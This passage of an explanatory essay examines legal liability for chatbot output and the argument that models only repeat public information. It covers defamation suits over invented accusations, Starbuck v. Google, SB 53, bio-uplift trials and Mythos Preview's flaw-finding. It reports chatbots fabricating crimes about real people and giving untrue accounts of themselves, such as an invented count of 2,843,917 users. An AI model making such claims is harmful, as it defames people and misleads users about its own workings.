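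Gorsuch took his four verbs from the statute, which lists tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among the services it covers. Those verbs are the best textual argument for protecting chatbots. Almost everything a language model can say about a real person comes from text that other people wrote, and the user's question determines which part appears in the answer. If a chatbot recites a false accusation it memorized from a newspaper, the newspaper provided the information, and the chatbot's maker seems no more responsible than a search engine that shows the same accusation.

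This argument doesn't work for an accusation that nobody had made before. The victim of a defamatory Facebook post can sue its author, but if a model invents a crime, there is no other author to sue. The recombination claim doesn't help the maker either. Even if the model only combined fragments of other people's sentences, none of those people accused the victim of anything, and whoever combined the fragments created the accusation at least "in part". Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect the companies behind chatbots, according to Reason.

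The retrieval argument would also fit awkwardly with what companies say about copyright. In Munich, OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text. An American appeals court dismissed claims against GitHub and OpenAI because their programming tools generate new works instead of altering copies of existing code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The retrieval and copyright arguments don't strictly contradict each other, since a newly written sentence can still pass on someone else's information. But a company would have to show that the information, including the false part, came from someone else.

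### Summaries of search results

The hardest case is a chatbot that summarizes pages found by external search. If a web page falsely calls a plumber a convicted thief and the chatbot repeats the claim, attributing it to the page, the falsehood came from the page, and "digest" describes fairly well what the chatbot did. But if one page is about the plumber, another is about a thief with a similar name, and the chatbot confuses the two people, both pages are accurate and the falsehood exists only in the summary.

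Ordinary search engines have produced a milder version of this error. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because its extract from a list of Texas court cases ran the end of one entry, about indecency with a child, into the next entry, which had his name in it. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only displayed automatically shortened text that someone else had written. An AI summary of the same list might have stated that O'Kroley had committed the offence, and the summarizer would have been the only source of that claim. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), points out that a platform that takes in users' content and publishes a transformed version can blur the line between publishing and creating.

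### What judges and Congress have decided

As of February 2026, according to the Daily Journal, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to defamation by a chatbot. The closest ruling since then is *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, in which a federal court in California held that Section 230 did not apply to advertising copy enhancements made by Meta's generative AI. The plaintiffs still lost, as Eric Goldman's blog reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). A court that refuses to protect AI's improvements to someone else's advertisement seems unlikely to protect an answer that AI wrote from scratch.

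Section 230 has also become less useful to companies generally. Its main benefit was that a judge could dismiss a case before the expensive stages. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled, in a case about social media, that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, called the ruling a huge deal because of its effect on early dismissal.

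Congress could settle the matter by amending Section 230. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove the statute's protection from claims involving generative AI, but it did not pass before that Congress ended. Even if it had, a victim would still have to win under ordinary defamation law, which is hard. That may be why OpenAI didn't need Section 230 in its first big case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI preferred not to risk an unfavourable ruling on Section 230 when it could win on other grounds.

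### Walters v OpenAI

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from the foundation. The lawsuit contained no such accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

ChatGPT wrote a plausible summary without looking anything up. According to the think tank AEI, it had first told Riehl that it could not access the internet or open the link he gave it, and that its information did not cover the period when the lawsuit began.

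In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Judge Tracie Cason gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the person. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way, because of OpenAI's general warnings and ChatGPT's specific ones. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and knew within about 90 minutes that it was false, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

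Cason also found that Walters had not shown fault. A public figure in the United States has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it makes things up. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. He had also suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

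The ruling is probably right on its facts, but those facts were unusually good for OpenAI. The only reader was an expert who didn't believe the answer, and ChatGPT had told him in the same conversation why he shouldn't. Few users get such specific warnings or know enough to doubt the answer.

### Google's AI summaries

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota with about 200 employees, has a stronger case. Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit. PPC Land reports in *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* that, according to the complaint, the AI had confused Wolf River with other companies. Google's search box also suggested adding "lawsuit" to the company's name.

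Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. It can name a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the summary. It put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as much stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts because Google had waited too long to ask for a transfer. The judge did not rule on the libel claim itself.

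Google has also failed to get two public figures' cases dismissed. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, complained that an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The Overview cited Wikipedia, which he says contained no such claim. The AI had apparently confused him with Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's case proceed. Google had argued that its summaries carry a notice that AI "may include mistakes", but the two sides disputed whether the notice had appeared.

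The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 answers from its AI tools, which included invented accusations of sexual assault and a made-up criminal record. Google does not contend that the answers were true. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (Adams 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She noted that Google had assumed, for this stage only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Section 230 was not among Google's three arguments. She declined to follow the Walters ruling because the judge in that case had evidence about who saw which warnings, and she did not yet have any.

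Starbuck relied partly on what the AI had told him about itself. It said that it had made false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. It probably made the number up, though the figure is exact enough to look like a log entry, because a language model has no record of its conversations with other people unless the product supplies one. Claude similarly gave an untrue account of how it adds. Adams did not endorse the number. At that stage she had to accept any allegation that could be true, and she thought it possible that Google's AI tracks its users and reported the number correctly. Evidence about how the system works will probably disprove the claim.

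Both men also argue that Google knew about the errors because they had complained. This is a good way to show fault, since a company that learns of a false statement and does nothing can no longer claim it didn't know. But a company can't correct a model by deleting one false entry. Keene says in his amended complaint of October 2026 that the summaries were still wrong in September, but made different false claims, such as that he had been a drug "kingpin".

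German courts don't apply Section 230, and at least one has treated an AI summary as the company's own speech. When people searched for two Munich publishers together with the word "scam", Google's summary said the company was known for dubious business practices. The summary confused the publishers with other firms, and none of the linked sources contained the connections it drew. Moody (2026) writes in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the Munich Regional Court barred Google from repeating the claims while the case continues, because the summary was Google's own content and not a list of results. Google is contesting the ruling, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that a second German court had taken the same view by October.

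Another Munich ruling, in the GEMA case, held that OpenAI's models contain copies of song lyrics. The two decisions are compatible because a model can store a famous song and still compose a false sentence about a small publisher. A court has to determine which happened in the case before it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can also be liable for chatbot mistakes that don't harm anyone's reputation. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to plan a trip after his grandmother's death. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not give the discount retroactively, but Moffatt didn't open it. Air Canada refused the refund.

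In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of it was accurate and another was not. Because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, it had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

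Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer service chatbots chose from prewritten replies, so the chatbot may have looked up its answer. But retrieval only helps a company avoid responsibility when the information came from somebody else, and any stored reply would have been Air Canada's own. The airline would have been as responsible for it as for a sentence that a model composed.

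### What a reasonable user believes

Rivers expected a customer to be able to trust what a company's chatbot told him, even when he had a link to the correct policy. Google argued nearly the opposite about its AI Overviews summaries in January 2026, when it told the court in Keene's case that, because of the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe the summaries convey facts, according to Mealey's in *Google* (2026).

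That is hard to reconcile with the Searchlight poll, in which the most common view was that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer. People who believe this have a good reason to rely on an accusation against a named person, since they will assume that somebody recorded it. They may also think "may include mistakes" refers to outdated entries, and not realize that the system might invent a murder conviction for an innocent man.

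Courts ask what a reasonable reader would understand from the particular statement. Google could reply that most people already know that AI makes mistakes, as the survey by Kelley and colleagues found, but a reader who knows that a source is sometimes wrong still doesn't know that a particular answer is wrong. People also know that newspapers make mistakes and still believe most of what they read there, and a newspaper that called an innocent man a murderer could not defend itself by pointing to its corrections column.

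The warnings in the Walters case were more useful because they were specific. ChatGPT displayed a message that it could not open the document Riehl wanted summarized, which gave him a reason to doubt that summary in particular. A company that wants to rely on its warnings would have a better argument if its product flagged claims about people that no source supported, or left them out.

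## Judging danger by what is already on the internet

In the United States, Section 230 may protect a chatbot's maker from a defamation claim if the chatbot only passed on what somebody else wrote. People argue similarly that a chatbot adds no danger when it explains how to do something harmful, because it only repeats what anyone could have found with a search engine.

The argument depends on two claims. The first is that everything a model writes is already public. This is close to the lookup belief, and it is false of the new mathematical proofs. The second is that published information is as useful with a search engine as with a model. That can be false even when the model only passes on published work. Bloom, for instance, did not know about the published solutions to ten Erdős problems until people found them by searching with ChatGPT.

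### The exclusion in California law

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, gives the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

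The law does not count the risk from a model's output if the public can already get the same information elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". Another foundation model does not qualify as such a source. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot.

The exclusion applies only if the information is public, so it covers a model that recites a web page but not one that works out something new. It therefore does not assume that AI systems only look things up. That belief would affect the law only if the people applying it assumed that the information is always public. The exclusion also matters less than it would in a law about compensation, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A developer can leave an excluded risk out of its published safety plans, and harm from that risk does not by itself count as an incident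 that the developer must report to the state within 15 days.

The wording grew out of an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 version covered abilities that could enable mass casualties or similar harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. The version that passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the new exclusion among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

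| Version | What decides whether a risk counts |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Whether the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from a source other than a model covered by the bill |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Whether the information is public in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model |

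### Reasons for and against

The main reason to exclude public information is that a developer should be responsible only for the danger its model adds. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that the clause limits the bill to "marginal risks" and leaves out what is "easily googleable". It compares this limit to the ordinary legal question of whether a malicious person could have caused the harm anyway. The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for the bill, also stressed that the bill left out public information. Without such a clause, a company might have to treat the contents of a chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk whenever its chatbot repeated them, and it would probably make the chatbot refuse ordinary students.

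Critics of the SB 1047 clause disagreed about whether it excluded too much or too little. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *My takes on SB 1047* argued that it excluded nearly everything, because smaller models that the bill did not cover already put most published information within an ordinary person's reach. On this reading, a developer would be responsible for little except new intellectual work by its model. Another contributor, in a discussion of the *Guide to SB 1047*, thought that the clause protected developers too little, because an ordinary person is not good at writing viruses.

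SB 53 avoids the first objection because it does not count foundation models as alternative sources. Suppose that each new model made a harmful task 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release would look alarming, but after five releases the chance of success would be about two and a half times what it was with the internet alone. A comparison with non-AI sources would show this increase, which a comparison with the previous model would miss.

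However, the newer clause no longer mentions an ordinary person, so an article that only a specialist would find or understand may count as publicly accessible. The words "substantially similar form" suggest a narrower reading, because a clear plan that a model assembles from twenty technical papers is arguably not similar in form to any of them. The clause does not specify how much a model may select, combine and simplify before its answer no longer counts as public information.

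### Comparing a model with the internet alone

Experiments can test the claim that a model helps no more than a search engine does. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give both groups internet access but only one group a model, and assign them the same task. If the model only provides what a search would have found, the groups should do about equally well.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the think tank RAND, describes an early experiment of this kind. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Experts then scored the plans' viability from 1 to 9.

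Plans made without a model scored 3.52 on average, and those made with one scored 3.30. None reached the scale's satisfactory range. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also noted that the models' troubling answers generally mirrored information already online. One team said its model "just saves time" and seemed to have nothing that was not in the literature.

These results fit the search-engine argument but are weak evidence for it, because only four teams worked without a model. The reported figures are compatible with a real effect anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the two models refused many questions, which sent its users back to Google, and refusals don't show what a model could have contributed. Mouton and colleagues thought the teams' make-up affected the scores more than access to a model did.

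OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger experiment in the same month. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked alone for up to five hours on written research tasks. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half got a version that did not refuse. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

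Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the OpenAI experiment measured people's access to information and not their ability to use it. He also reported criticism of a statistical correction that OpenAI had used. Researchers who run many tests will get some impressive results by luck, so the correction demands stronger evidence from each test. This also makes them more likely to miss a real but modest effect, which is arguably worse than a false alarm in a study meant to give early warning.

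The average gains in the study were positive, but the experiment could not distinguish a small gain from no gain. The study therefore does not support the headline of one article about it, *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, or show that the model added nothing, as some people have read it.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Because a written plan is far from a laboratory result, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience in a real laboratory. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and had no teachers. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The study set five tasks, and the judges did not know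 which group had produced each result.

The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who had started.

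Other results favoured the models. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without completed the step. Hong and colleagues had not planned either analysis before they saw the data, so these results are less convincing than the main one, but they suggest that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

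Given the trial's results, mid-2025 models are unlikely to give people like these a very large benefit. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

The result also depends on who used the models and when. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never sent one a photograph of their work. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and the leading companies have since replaced all the models used in it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

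In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that current models do raise the danger. They object to safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people usually learn from a teacher and find hard to put into words. Hong's trial gives them some support, because more than half of the people with only the internet managed one task that experts had expected to depend heavily on such skill. But hardly anyone completed the whole core sequence, with or without a model.

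### Facts and tutoring

A search engine gives everybody the same page, but a model can explain a step again in simpler words, work out which of several instructions fits the user's situation, and suggest why an attempt failed. A student with a calculus textbook usually learns faster with a tutor, even if the tutor adds no facts that aren't in the book. So a model could be more useful than a search even if it contained only published facts.

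Advice about one person's failed attempt is also unlikely to exist anywhere else in a similar form, so the SB 53 exclusion probably doesn't cover it. In the laboratory trial, the quality of this kind of help varied by task. The models gave usable instructions for a routine task, and people who had the models succeeded about six days sooner on average. On a task that needed detailed analysis, the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches practical skills better than text does.

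The participants' opinions of the models also changed between the second week and the eighth. People with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models, who could only guess, became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Flaws that nobody had published

The argument from public information is harder to make about software flaws. No website describes a mistake in a web browser's code until somebody finds it, so a model that finds one first can't have looked it up.

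On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their software first. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. These are separate skills, since an attacker has to notice a weakness and then build something that takes advantage of it.

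Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each skill. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Many of these tests give the model a description of a known flaw and require it to build a working attack. Building the attack is most of the work and takes skill that few people have, even when the flaw is already public. Attacks on some of these older flaws may have been in the training data. That might explain part of a score, but not working attacks on previously unknown flaws.

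The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted serious flaws at 21 organizations whose software the new programme covered. The number was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The start-up AISLE reported that some small models, which anyone can download, could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples.

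The two best-documented cases differ. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model had not found any new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The curl result suggests that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought the new model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

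The argument from public information still fails, because the earlier tools were also finding unpublished flaws. The dispute was about how much better one AI system was than others, and nobody in it had to assume that any of the systems was getting flaws from a website.

SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information wouldn't apply to a newly found flaw. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it probably wouldn't cover an attack that a person requested from a model and then directed. SB 1047 expressly covered a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

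### Assuming abilities without evidence

People can also make the opposite mistake of believing in a dangerous new ability before anyone has shown it. The planners of the laboratory trial assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with models. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. In the trial, fewer than 7 per cent of each group completed the tasks, so both the planners and the survey respondents had overestimated what novices could do and how much the models would help.

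It was easy to make the same mistake about the Mythos announcement, because most outsiders could not try the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who suspected it was overhyped and complained that nobody could tell what role people had played in finding the flaws. That complaint was reasonable at the time. Wiblin, accused of being too alarmist, replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that there was a 50/50 chance people had overstated the model's abilities.

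Outside testing then settled part of the question. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model could succeed against well-defended systems. Epoch AI also found that some comparisons that made the model look ordinary were unsound. A few had used an early version, weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and others relied on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

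### When "already public" is a sound test

The test works well when a model gives back roughly what a few searches would have found and the user needs nothing more. It also takes little effort, since a developer can search for an answer instead of running a trial. It is probably the right test for passages that models recite from their training data.

Judging danger by what is already on the internet misses the risk when a model helps people choose, adapt or apply information, or when it produces something nobody had published. For the first kind of help, the March 2024 wording is better because it depends on how much harder the task would be without the model. Measuring that takes a trial, though. Hong's trial lasted eight weeks, and the results came out six months later, by which time the companies had newer models. Regulators who insist on such evidence will always be judging an older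 model than the one people are using. Without it, they have only forecasts, which were badly wrong about this trial.

Software flaws are easier to judge because a working attack on a test copy shows that a flaw is real, and the program's maintainers can usually say whether they already knew about it.
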